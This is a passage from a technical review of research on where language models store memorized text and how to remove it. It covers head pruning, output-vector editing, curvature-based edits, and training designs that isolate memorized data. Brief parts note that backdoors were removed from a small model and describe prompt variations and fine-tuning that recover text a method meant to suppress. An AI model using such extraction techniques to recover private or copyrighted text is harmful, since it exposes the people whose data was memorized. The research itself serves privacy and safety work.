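The researchers also investigated why removing heads has this effect. At each position, a head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the current and earlier tokens. They called its attention saturated when one token received more than 95% of the total. Saturation was 1.40 times as common on memorized as on non-memorized sequences in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as common in GPT2-XL. After they removed the chosen heads, these ratios fell to 1.22 and 1.32. Saturated heads also attended mostly to the same token more often when the sequence was memorized.

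The models were far more confident on memorized text. In GPT2-XL, the top token's score on memorized text was on average 7.68 points above the runner-up's, a lead that makes the top token about 2,200 times as likely. On other text the average lead was 2.02 points, or about 7.5 to 1. Removing the heads reduced the lead to 3.86 on memorized text, or about 47 to 1, but only to 1.76 on other text.

A plausible explanation is that many heads pick out the same earlier token and together produce a confident prediction. Removing some of those heads would weaken the prediction, so the model would more easily depart from the passage. But the researchers call their evidence correlational. They measured saturation and confidence before and after the removal, and did not change saturation on its own.

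Predictable text could produce the same pattern even if the model had not memorized it. As in the attention study by Dentan and colleagues, the researchers didn't compare memorized sequences with equally predictable ones that the models had not memorized. Making attention less sharp in the complete model and then testing both kinds of text would be a more direct test of the explanation.

### Changing what a neuron adds

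Output Vector Editing, the method of Hakimi and colleagues, works on feed-forward neurons instead of attention heads. It changes a neuron's output vector but not its activation. The researchers give two reasons for not switching neurons off: a neuron may serve many purposes, and the model can often still reproduce the memorized passage afterward.

In the earlier example from *Pride and Prejudice*, switching off the first neuron still left "single" ahead of "new" by 2 to 1. If we instead change that neuron's output vector from (0, 2) to (0, −2), its activation of 1.5 makes it contribute (0, −3). Adding the second neuron's (1, 2) gives (1, −1). Now "new" wins, because the first neuron lowers the score for "single".

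To choose the change, the method first calculates how strongly the output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ affects the score of the target token *t*. This is $\mathbf{u}_t^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the token. The method then requests a new value of

$$q_i = -\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i)\,\bigl|\mathbf{u}_t^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i\bigr|$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. Hakimi and colleagues set β to 20, which asks for an opposing effect 20 times as strong as the original.

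The method can rarely achieve this in full. An output vector in OLMo-7B has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so no edit can change one token's score without affecting others. The method finds the change that comes closest to the request while disturbing the other scores as little as possible. If it achieves a fraction $c_t$ of the requested change, a neuron that initially supported the token has its contribution multiplied by

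$$1-(1+\beta)\,c_t = 1-21\,c_t$$

With $c_t$ = 0.02, the neuron keeps 58% of its support for the token. With $c_t$ = 0.2, it opposes the token 3.2 times as strongly as it originally supported it. In the simplest version of the method, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a typical fraction of at least 0.2.

The main version therefore chooses where in the passage to intervene. It scores each suitable token by predicted suppression relative to the size of the edit, applies the best edit, and rescores the remaining tokens. It makes at most five or 20 changes to output vectors.

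### A ranking that depends on decoding

Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on the 634 passages they had confirmed OLMo-7B could reproduce. For each passage they generated 21 outputs of 20 tokens: one with greedy decoding, five with beam search and 15 with sampling. A passage counted as recovered if any output closely matched the original, as measured by the short phrases they shared.

The closest rival was REVS, which Tomer Ashuach and colleagues published in 2025. It also edits output vectors, but does so by moving the unwanted token down a neuron's ranking of the vocabulary. These are the shares of passages that the model still reproduced:

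| Intervention | Greedy decoding | At least one of 21 outputs | Average changes to output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 12.62% | 32.02% | 376 |
| Output Vector Editing, at most 5 changes | 14.51% | 24.45% | 5 |
| Output Vector Editing, at most 20 changes | 1.10% | 2.05% | 19 |
| Setting the vectors from the 5-change version to zero | 49.84% | 71.92% | 5 |
| Editing random neurons instead | 99.53% | 100.00% | 5 |

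With greedy decoding alone, REVS appears slightly better than the five-change version, but with all 21 outputs it is clearly worse. This is probably because some REVS edits leave the correct token slightly less probable than another token, so greedy decoding never picks it but sampling often does. On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the number of outputs to 76 raised recovery from 25% to 29% for the five-change version and from 28% to 42% for REVS. Even 76 outputs may not find everything.

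Zeroing the output vectors left 72% of the passages recoverable, while editing the same vectors left only 24%. Much of the edit's success therefore comes from what it adds, not from removing whatever the neurons stored. The choice of neurons still matters, because the same edit to random neurons did almost nothing. But the method selects neurons that contribute a lot at the relevant position, and most random neurons probably contribute little there. A harder comparison would use random neurons that are equally active.

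The five-change version also did more harm than REVS to predictions of the same tokens elsewhere. An edit that suppresses "single" in Austen's opening might also affect "every single day". The researchers collected other contexts in which the original model correctly predicted the edited tokens, and found damage in 19.31% of them, compared with 4.06% for REVS. With up to 20 changes, this rose to 53.34%. General tests barely reflected this damage, since after a single request the five-change version changed accuracy on three benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points.

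Damage accumulated when the researchers applied many removal requests to the same model. After 50 requests, the five-change version had raised perplexity by only 1.30, from 16.59. After 100, its average increase was 52.88, ranging from 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order of the edits, compared with an average of 2.10 for REVS. Only 3.7% of the 100 passages were still recoverable by then, compared with 26.0% for REVS, but this lower rate is partly due to the damage to the model.

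On the three other models tested, however, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than either version of Output Vector Editing. Hakimi and colleagues had also developed their method on 240 of the 634 OLMo-7B passages, while running REVS with fixed settings. The reversal is strong evidence that greedy decoding is an inadequate test, but it does little to show which method is better in general.

### Learning which weights to delete

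BalancedSubnet, which did best in the tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, learns which weights to delete under a penalty for harming performance on ordinary text. They also tested Subnet, a version without the penalty. On Pythia-6.9B, Subnet left 3.2% of the sequences memorized, about half as many as BalancedSubnet, but raised perplexity three times as much. On Pythia-2.8B, BalancedSubnet reduced the share of memorized sequences from 53.5% to 9.1% in about a minute and a half.

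It also removed the backdoors in the small TinyMem language model, where all five neuron-based methods had failed completely, but it raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. Further training on clean data removed the backdoors too and lowered perplexity, but took about an hour instead of 15 minutes.

These results show that a model can lose a list of passages without becoming useless. They are weaker evidence about where the passages were stored, because the search used the passages as a guide and had great freedom in choosing which weights to remove. BalancedSubnet also works only on text that someone has already found. To stop a model from reciting memorized text in general, a company would need a method that also works on passages it hasn't found.

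### Curvature as a sign of memorization

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. It uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance *d* in a direction with curvature *h* raises the loss by about ½*hd*².

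Earlier researchers had found high curvature for individual memorized examples, because a small disturbance can break an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues average over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 texts, because the model uses it for all of them. Another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature is 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the research company Goodfire's explanation of the work, describes a flat direction as one where changing the weights affects the loss on very few examples.

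The full matrix of curvatures is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers approximate it. They run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix *W*, they record the activations **a** that enter it and the gradients **g** on its output side, and compute two much smaller matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}], \qquad G=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}]$$

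The eigenvectors of *A* are the independent directions in which the inputs vary, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures the strength of one direction $\mathbf{v}_j$. The eigenvectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of *G* do the same for the gradients. Every weight matrix is then a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij}=\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}W\mathbf{v}_j$$

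The estimated curvature of a component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The method selects components from highest curvature to lowest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for the inputs and 3 and 1 for the gradients, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total of 20, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that component.

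The researchers used this threshold for the input weights of the feed-forward blocks in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a later model in the OLMo family. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet and with a simpler method called singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components by size and deletes the smallest, without using any text. They tested memorized web passages and famous quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens:

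| Method | Web passages reproduced, 7B | Quotations reproduced, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Quotations reproduced, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Loss curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 39.6% | 26.94 |

None of the methods used the quotations to choose what to delete, so the curvature method suppresses memorized text that nobody had listed. It did need some known memorized passages, which the researchers used to choose the layers and the threshold. On the smaller model, it suppressed more quotations than BalancedSubnet but raised perplexity more.

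On the 7B model, SVD did almost as well as the curvature method, with slightly lower perplexity, even though it doesn't use the loss. This makes it harder to credit curvature alone for the results. The researchers suggest that a matrix's small components may happen to coincide with directions of low curvature. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on the 1B model.

Whether BalancedSubnet failed on the quotations depends on the purpose. Someone deleting a customer's address, for example, would not want to remove Shakespeare from the model too. The paper's main text counts suppressing the quotations as a success, but its appendix describes them as a check on whether a method preserves knowledge it was not meant to remove. By that standard, leaving 60% of them intact is better than leaving 16%.

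The model also lost 40% of the quotations even though BalancedSubnet was trained on web passages, which is informative about localization. The results on web passages would be even more informative if the method had not been trained on the passages used to test it, but the sources disagree about whether it was. The paper states that the researchers trained on half of the passages and tested on the other half, while Goodfire's explanation describes the tested passages as ones the method had trained on.

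### The cost to arithmetic and facts

The curvature edit also impaired factual recall and mathematics, which most users want a model to keep. The edited 7B model retained 74% to 86% of its original performance on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. It retained more on logical reasoning (95% to 106%) and on questions whose answers were in the prompt (93% to 99%).

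In one word problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, with the right number for each city, but added the numbers up to 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, the model's accuracy changed little for relations that are common in text, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for naming companies' chief executives.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why the edit harms arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other texts need. Either would produce low average curvature. The flat directions that the edit removes therefore seem to hold whatever the model rarely uses, which includes memorized passages but isn't limited to them.

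### Suppressed text that is still there

Activation steering is the clearest example of suppression without removal. It adds a fixed vector to the model's running state during generation but changes no weights, so the memorized text is still stored and would return when the steering stopped. When Hakimi and colleagues tested steering as a comparison on their 634 passages, the model reproduced 13.88% of them under greedy decoding and 28.39% in at least one of 21 outputs. This was about as good as their five-change edit, though the outputs were more repetitive. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* reports that even steering directions chosen at random from a large set of learned features suppressed the openings of well-known books in Google's Gemma, with little loss of performance. Removing attention heads is just as reversible, because the gates that turn them off can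 be reopened.

It is harder to know what memorized text remains after a permanent edit. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought back much of the text that instruction tuning had hidden, so text that an edit seems to remove may still be recoverable. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed memories and expect that they may resurface after further training.

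Merullo and colleagues also tested their edit with Huang and colleagues' method, which varies the position of the prompt within the memorized passage. The average length of the exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. Huang and colleagues had found increases from 19 to 35 and from 23 to 36 tokens for two older methods. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the newer methods are more robust. The newer methods do leave shorter matches, but changing the prompt roughly doubled their length, a larger proportional increase than for either older method.

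Output Vector Editing may have a similar weakness. It changes the model's predictions at a few tokens and relies on the resulting error to keep the model from reproducing the rest of the passage. If a user supplied the suppressed word in the prompt, the model might resume the passage. Hakimi and colleagues always tested recovery from the original prefix, so their results don't rule this out, and they don't claim to have removed the underlying information.

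Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found text that was missing from a model's output though nobody had tried to suppress it. They prompted checkpoints of Pythia-1B with 32 tokens from complex sequences that the model had apparently seen only once, and compared its output with the next 64 tokens. For some sequences, the output was more than 50 edits away from the correct text at step 10,000 but came within ten edits during the next 10,000 steps, without the model seeing the sequence again.

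The researchers then returned to the checkpoint from step 10,000 and made 200 copies, each with a little random noise added to every weight. For these sequences, the best of the 200 outputs was often close to the original text. The same procedure failed on sequences the model never memorized and on ones it had not yet seen, so picking the best of 200 attempts doesn't explain the result. They also sampled 200 outputs from the unaltered checkpoint at each of four temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, but this did not reliably recover the sequences either.

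The texts described as "seen only once" may have appeared in the training data in other versions. The published examples include an automatic reply from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, and such texts usually circulate in many versions. The researchers repeated their analysis after excluding sequences that shared 30 consecutive tokens with another training text, but versions with shorter overlaps could remain. Either way, the checkpoint contained enough information to produce the text, and ordinary prompting had failed to reveal it.

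Duan and colleagues detected the hidden sequences from the model's loss, which was much lower on them than on sequences the model had not memorized. A low loss doesn't mean that sampling will reproduce a long passage. If the model gives each of 64 correct tokens a probability of 80%, the chance of sampling all of them is less than one in a million.

Researchers could test whether an edit removed a memorized passage by computing the edited model's loss on each token, given the true preceding tokens, and comparing it with the loss of a similar model that never trained on the passage. If the edited model still predicts most of the tokens much better, it has retained much of the text. Similar losses are better evidence of removal than a failed attempt to generate the passage, although further training or a different prompt might still bring it back.

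## Models trained with known memorized data

When a passage comes from a model's original training data, researchers usually don't have a comparison model trained without it. Some therefore train their own models on data they choose, so they know which texts it contains and how many copies of each. They can also train a second model in the same way but without those texts. If the second model also completes a passage, the first didn't need to memorize it to do so.

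Training is expensive, so most of these models are small or trained on little data. A model may also memorize the texts researchers choose differently from the text in ordinary training data.

### Images with the wrong label

The approach to localization began with image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in three standard collections of small images to a wrong class, then trained networks until they reproduced almost every label. A network has to memorize a picture of a cat labeled "truck", because nothing it has learned about cats leads to that answer. Earlier researchers had concluded that this memorization happens in the last few layers.

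To find where a network stores wrong labels, Maini and colleagues compared the gradients from mislabeled and correctly labeled images in every layer. No layer stood out. Throughout the network, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions and were about equally large, although the mislabeled images made up only a tenth of the data. This is weak evidence about location, because the researchers also found that the two gradients largely canceled out. Gradients that nearly cancel must be about equally large and point in nearly opposite directions, and this would be true in every layer no matter where the network stored the wrong labels.

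Resetting layers gives clearer evidence. The researchers replaced one layer of a trained network with a version saved before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. Doing this to the last layers hardly reduced the number of wrong labels the network reproduced. The researchers then reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained that layer alone on correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining hadn't included those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels.

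This test can show that a layer is unnecessary, but not that it is necessary. If the wrong labels don't come back, retraining may have found different weights that fit the correctly labeled images equally well. For one layer of a network that read handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels exceeded 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

The layers that mattered also varied between networks, and they were usually important for correctly labeled images too. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which looked for memorization layer by layer in 12 language classification tasks, suggests that different experimental designs and definitions of memorization may explain why researchers disagree about which layers matter.

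Maini and colleagues also removed individual neurons, counting each channel as one neuron in convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. At each step, they used gradients to choose the neuron to switch off, aiming to raise the loss on one image while keeping the loss on other training images low. They repeated this until the network's prediction for the chosen image changed, which took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The neurons came from many layers, and removing those for a mislabeled image reduced the network's performance on other images less than removing those for a correctly labeled one.

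The researchers conclude that a few neurons, spread across the layers, store each memorized example. But the number of neurons that must be removed to change the network's answer may be smaller than the number that store the example. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabeled "truck", and that general features give "cat" 8 points while the network's memory of the example gives "truck" 10. Removing neurons that contribute just over 2 of those 10 points changes the answer but leaves most of the memory in place. When a cat is correctly labeled, its general features support the label, so more neurons must be removed to change the answer.

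### Choosing the neurons in advance

Maini and colleagues then tried to determine where a network memorizes. They adapted dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, into what they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training image also has a small fixed set of extra neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons. These are the shares of labels that the network reproduced before and after they did so:

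| Images | Mislabeled: before | After | Correctly labeled: before | After | New images: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.3% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Guessing at random would match about 10% of the wrong labels. The networks scored well below that, probably because they now gave most of these images their true class. Among the images whose labels had not been altered, most of those no longer classified as labeled were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original collection, so they had probably been memorized too. A network trained on the photographs with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels.

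This is strong evidence that training can confine memorization to chosen neurons. It doesn't show where memorization would occur in an ordinary network, because the training method created that location. A wrong label is also easier to isolate than a memorized passage. The label is a single output that contradicts everything else the network has learned, whereas a passage is a long series of outputs, most of which agree with what the model has learned about language.

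### How many copies a model needs

Huang and colleagues extended the twin design to text. With their two copies of a Pythia checkpoint, described earlier, they could also vary how often each added text appeared. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, and a copy of each with its tokens shuffled. They measured memorization by prompting the model with stretches from throughout a passage and recording the longest exact continuation.

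When a passage appeared only once in training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it, or about five if the passage was shuffled. In Pythia's original training, 94% of the sequences that this model memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million examples, which is at least roughly 30 times in total.

Better models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. After 20 appearances, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had memorized longer stretches than the 160-million-parameter model had after 40, and later checkpoints of both models memorized more than earlier ones. The models also usually memorized ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. We would expect word order to matter much less if a model stored a passage as an arbitrary string attached to a distinctive opening.

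These experiments briefly continued training an existing model, with each text appearing far more densely than most web text does. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models from scratch. Its main release has four pairs of models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on filtered web text, and the other trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each added text to appear between 0 and 256 times and removed matching documents from the rest of the data. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

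Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones. In extra 1-billion-parameter models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were not measurably memorized by the end. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were memorized more than texts spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues recommend training on more data and placing sensitive texts early. The second recommendation assumes that the developer already knows which texts are sensitive and that no more copies appear later in training.

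Because the researchers assigned the copies at random, the suite is a fair way to evaluate membership tests. These are the AUCs of the simple loss test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Added texts | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Made-up biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
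| Questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best of three alternative tests raised the one-copy figures to only 0.545 to 0.580. All four tests use only the model under examination, but a tester could also use the twin as a reference model. The table therefore probably understates how much a tester could learn from a single copy.

The choice of measure also affects when memorization seems to begin. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was significantly lower after four copies, but exact reproduction became detectable only at 16. With 16 copies of a biography, someone whose prompt included most of the person's details could infer a missing one almost every time, while someone who knew only the name did much worse.

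*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites the work of Huang and colleagues and the Hubble models as evidence that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. Dentan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random strings need at least a few dozen copies to be memorized. Substantial repetition does seem necessary for models of up to about 8 billion parameters to reproduce long passages, but a single copy was enough to raise the accuracy of some Hubble models on three sets of test questions.

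Two other projects vary the training itself. von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared ordinary training with training in which a model also learns to fill gaps in the middle of a text. In the gap-filling models, extraction rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The ordinary models more often gave high probability to long exact continuations. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained families of models that differ only in how strongly training encourages memorization. A higher setting raised accuracy on examples the models had seen and left accuracy on new ones stable. Researchers could use such families to check whether a proposed location responds to memorization rather than to some other difference between models.

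### What the prefix triggers

Huang and colleagues also used their models to test which parts of a memorized passage depend on memory. They had a model generate a passage up to a certain token, then replaced the hidden state at one layer and one position in the prefix with the state from an unrelated text. If the model still produced the correct next token, that token did not depend on the replaced state.

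Further into the passage, fewer tokens depended on the prefix. Many depended on nearby words instead, in ways that resembled grammar. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the prefix. The researchers found no single internal state of the prefix that the whole continuation depended on.

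The swaps between twins tested whether the memorizing model needed special machinery to use what the prefix had triggered. For each layer *i*, the researchers copied states from the memorizing model into its twin in three ways, and counted how often the twin then produced the memorized token. Take a feed-forward block. In the baseline, $p_{\text{none}}$, the twin received the surrounding states but its block got nothing new. For $p_{\text{in}}$, the block also received the memorizing model's input but used the twin's own weights. For $p_{\text{out}}$, the twin received the finished output of the memorizing model's block. The share of the effect that the twin's weights could reproduce is

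$$R_i = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the three rates were 10%, 34% and 50%, for instance, *R* would be 24/40, or 60%. In most layers, *R* was above 50% for both attention and feed-forward blocks, so weights that had never trained on the passage could produce more than half of the rise from the first rate to the third. *R* fell to about 30% in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4, so the researchers think these layers probably store memorized information. In another experiment, models could still memorize passages when their attention heads stayed frozen.

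These results led Huang and colleagues to conclude that a passage is not stored in any single place. In their view, the prefix triggers abstract states that are spread over many positions and determine only some of the tokens. If so, a method that deletes a few components would either leave part of the passage intact or damage the model's language ability.

The evidence for the role of language ability is stronger than the evidence for the claim about location. The swaps within one model show that the information is spread over positions in the text, but it could still be stored in a small set of weights. The same weights could be used at every position to look up the next word from the last few. Later tokens would then depend on recent words instead of the prefix, as the researchers observed.

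The comparison between twins has a similar weakness. Both models came from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same data, so most of their weights were bound to be nearly interchangeable. The copied input to a layer also includes whatever the lower layers have retrieved, so *R* can be high in an upper layer even if the memorized text is stored in a lower layer.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that the training updates from memorized texts were aligned with those texts most strongly in the feed-forward blocks, but most of the weights whose removal stopped extraction were in attention layers. So most of the learning about a passage may happen in a different part of the model from where an intervention can most easily stop its extraction.

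Huang and colleagues make a stronger case by testing what removal methods leave behind. They varied the position of the prompt, as described earlier, and also replaced words in it with similar ones. For two methods based on fine-tuning, the share of passages from which they could extract all 50 tokens rose from 22% to 56%. A third method, which switched off neurons, resisted extraction better, but the model often repeated itself or produced other broken text. Evidently, more than one opening can trigger the memorized text, so much of it can still be extracted if a method blocks only the exact original opening.

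### Why natural text is harder to remove

If a model recites a passage partly by using its general language ability, ordinary prose should be harder to remove from the model than nonsense. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested this with a 344-million-parameter model and TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. They made two versions of the training data, each with 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In one version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories.

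The researchers then applied Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients, two localization methods from the earlier benchmarks, and switched off the neurons the methods selected. Removing natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. Integrated Gradients removed the random strings very effectively but left much more of the natural stories in place.

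Their explanation is that training prefers to reuse what the model already has. Suppose that memorizing a token requires raising its score by 2. The model could do this with one weight reserved for this text, raising it from 0 to 2. Or, if the text strongly activates four features that the model also uses for other text, it could raise four shared weights by 0.5 each. Leaving aside the values that those weights already have, the sums of the squared changes are

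$$2^2 = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$$

In the simplified linear network that Ghosal and colleagues analyze, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it favors storing a memorized text in weights that other texts also use. Deleting the memorized text afterwards means changing weights that those other texts depend on. Random strings activate fewer of the shared features, so sharing weights reduces the sum less for them.

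The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training examples, or 39%, so the model learned much of its English from the texts the researchers later tried to remove. In ordinary training, a memorized passage is a tiny part of the data.

Ghosal and colleagues measure forgetting by how much the loss on the memorized text rises, but forgetting can also raise the loss less on natural text than on random strings. The loss on a simple story is low even for a model that has never seen it, so once the model has forgotten the story, only damage to its general ability can raise the loss further. For a random string from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, forgetting alone can raise the loss to about 10.8. A fairer comparison would measure how far each removal moves the loss toward that of a twin model that never saw the text, as a share of the original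 gap.

In *Don't Forget!*, the 1-billion-parameter model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences after about 10,000 steps, around when its score on a basic grammar test first leveled off. Memorization and grammatical ability develop together, so training has no later stage of memorization alone.

Wei and colleagues used Hubble to test unlearning on texts that had appeared 256 times. They tried three methods for removing half of these texts while keeping the other half. The standard twin showed how well a model would predict the removed texts if it had forgotten them. None of the methods reached that level without also worsening the model's predictions of the texts it was supposed to keep. These methods fine-tune the model and are not meant to locate a passage, so the result is better evidence of how hard selective removal is than of where the texts were stored.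 Wei and colleagues suggest using the inserted texts to test localization, but did not do so.

### Building separation into training

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to avoid this entanglement by training different neurons on different texts. They divided the neurons of each feed-forward block into two groups, then let repeated stories change only the first group's weights and all other stories change only the second's. This model was worse than a normal one even with all its neurons active, partly because most of them had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the group trained on repeated stories made the model worse still, and this added damage grew during training.

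The damage occurred because both groups were active for every text. For example, if the group trained on repeated stories adds 2 points to a word's score in ordinary text, the other neurons learn to subtract 2. When the researchers then remove the first group, the subtraction remains, and the word's score is 2 points too low.

Memorization sinks avoid this by giving every sequence its own combination of extra neurons, as example-tied dropout does for images. In the notation used earlier for a feed-forward block, the output for a sequence *z* during training is

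$$\mathrm{FF}_z(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{i \in \text{pool}} m_i(z)\,a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $m_i(z)$ is 1 if the sequence's identification number selects neuron *i*, and 0 otherwise. The same sequence always selects the same neurons. In the 344-million-parameter model, each layer has 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept 70% of them always active and put the rest in the pool, and each sequence activated 30% of the pool, or about 370 neurons. Thousands of sequences therefore had to share pool neurons in different combinations.

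The shared neurons can also learn a repeated story, but they forget it faster. If a story returns every 40 steps, training on the 39 texts in between changes the shared neurons. A given pool neuron is active for only about 12 of those texts, so it keeps more of what it learned. Because the pool neurons already predict the story well, its next appearance also changes the shared neurons less. The shared neurons work with a different combination of pool neurons for each text, so they can't rely on any particular combination.

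After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool. The model then predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model, and better than one that had never seen the repeated copies. Its loss on the repeated stories, which had been close to zero with normal training, rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. This was a better trade-off than either localization method achieved on a normal model.

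Ghosal and colleagues found similar results at a larger scale, training models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Predictions on new stories remained about as good as with normal training, or better than without the repetition. But a model can still remember much of a repeated story after half of the gap is closed. If the loss on new stories is 1.6 and the loss on repeated ones rises from almost 0 to 0.8, the model still gives each correct token in a repeated story a typical probability of 45%, compared with 20% in a new one. The researchers report losses, not extraction rates, and leave resistance to determined extraction for future work.

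The method also depends on recognizing when two texts are the same. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identification numbers, but much less well at 50%. In the larger models, the number is a hash, a code computed from the document's exact tokens, so changing a single word would normally assign the document to unrelated neurons. This could be a serious problem for web data, since many texts circulate online in slightly different versions. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, deleting every exact copy of a passage did not always stop a model from completing it. A developer would need a way to give all versions of a text the same number.

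Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, isolate whole subjects instead of single passages. With their method, selective gradient masking, training on texts about an unwanted subject changes only a small dedicated set of attention heads and neurons. They switch that set off while training on some of the other texts, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. This directly addresses the problem that made the simpler masking experiment fail. A broad subject is probably also easier to separate than a hundred stories that resemble the other stories in the data.

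Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and then removed the weights dedicated to biology. At the same performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out, though it required about 6% more computation. Filtering fails whenever a classifier misses an article, but in a smaller experiment with Spanish as the unwanted material, unlabeled Spanish text still mainly changed the dedicated weights. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects also needed 92 million, so by this measure removal was about as thorough as never teaching the subject. The experiment measured knowledge of biology rather than recitation of particular articles.

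Training of this kind has to start early. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable components to a model that had already finished its original training, then trained it further on hazardous biology using selective gradient masking. With the new components removed, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge. Masking had kept new training out of the original weights but did not affect what they already contained. Two more mechanisms, designed to draw out the old knowledge, lowered the score only to 64.3%.

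## The same question in image generators

Image generators also reproduce training data, and researchers disagree about whether a few neurons store each memorized image. They have tested this more rigorously than with text by removing the suspected neurons and then searching for other inputs that would make the model produce the image again.

### From a caption to an image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In training, the developer adds random noise ε to an image, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$, the step number *t* and the caption:

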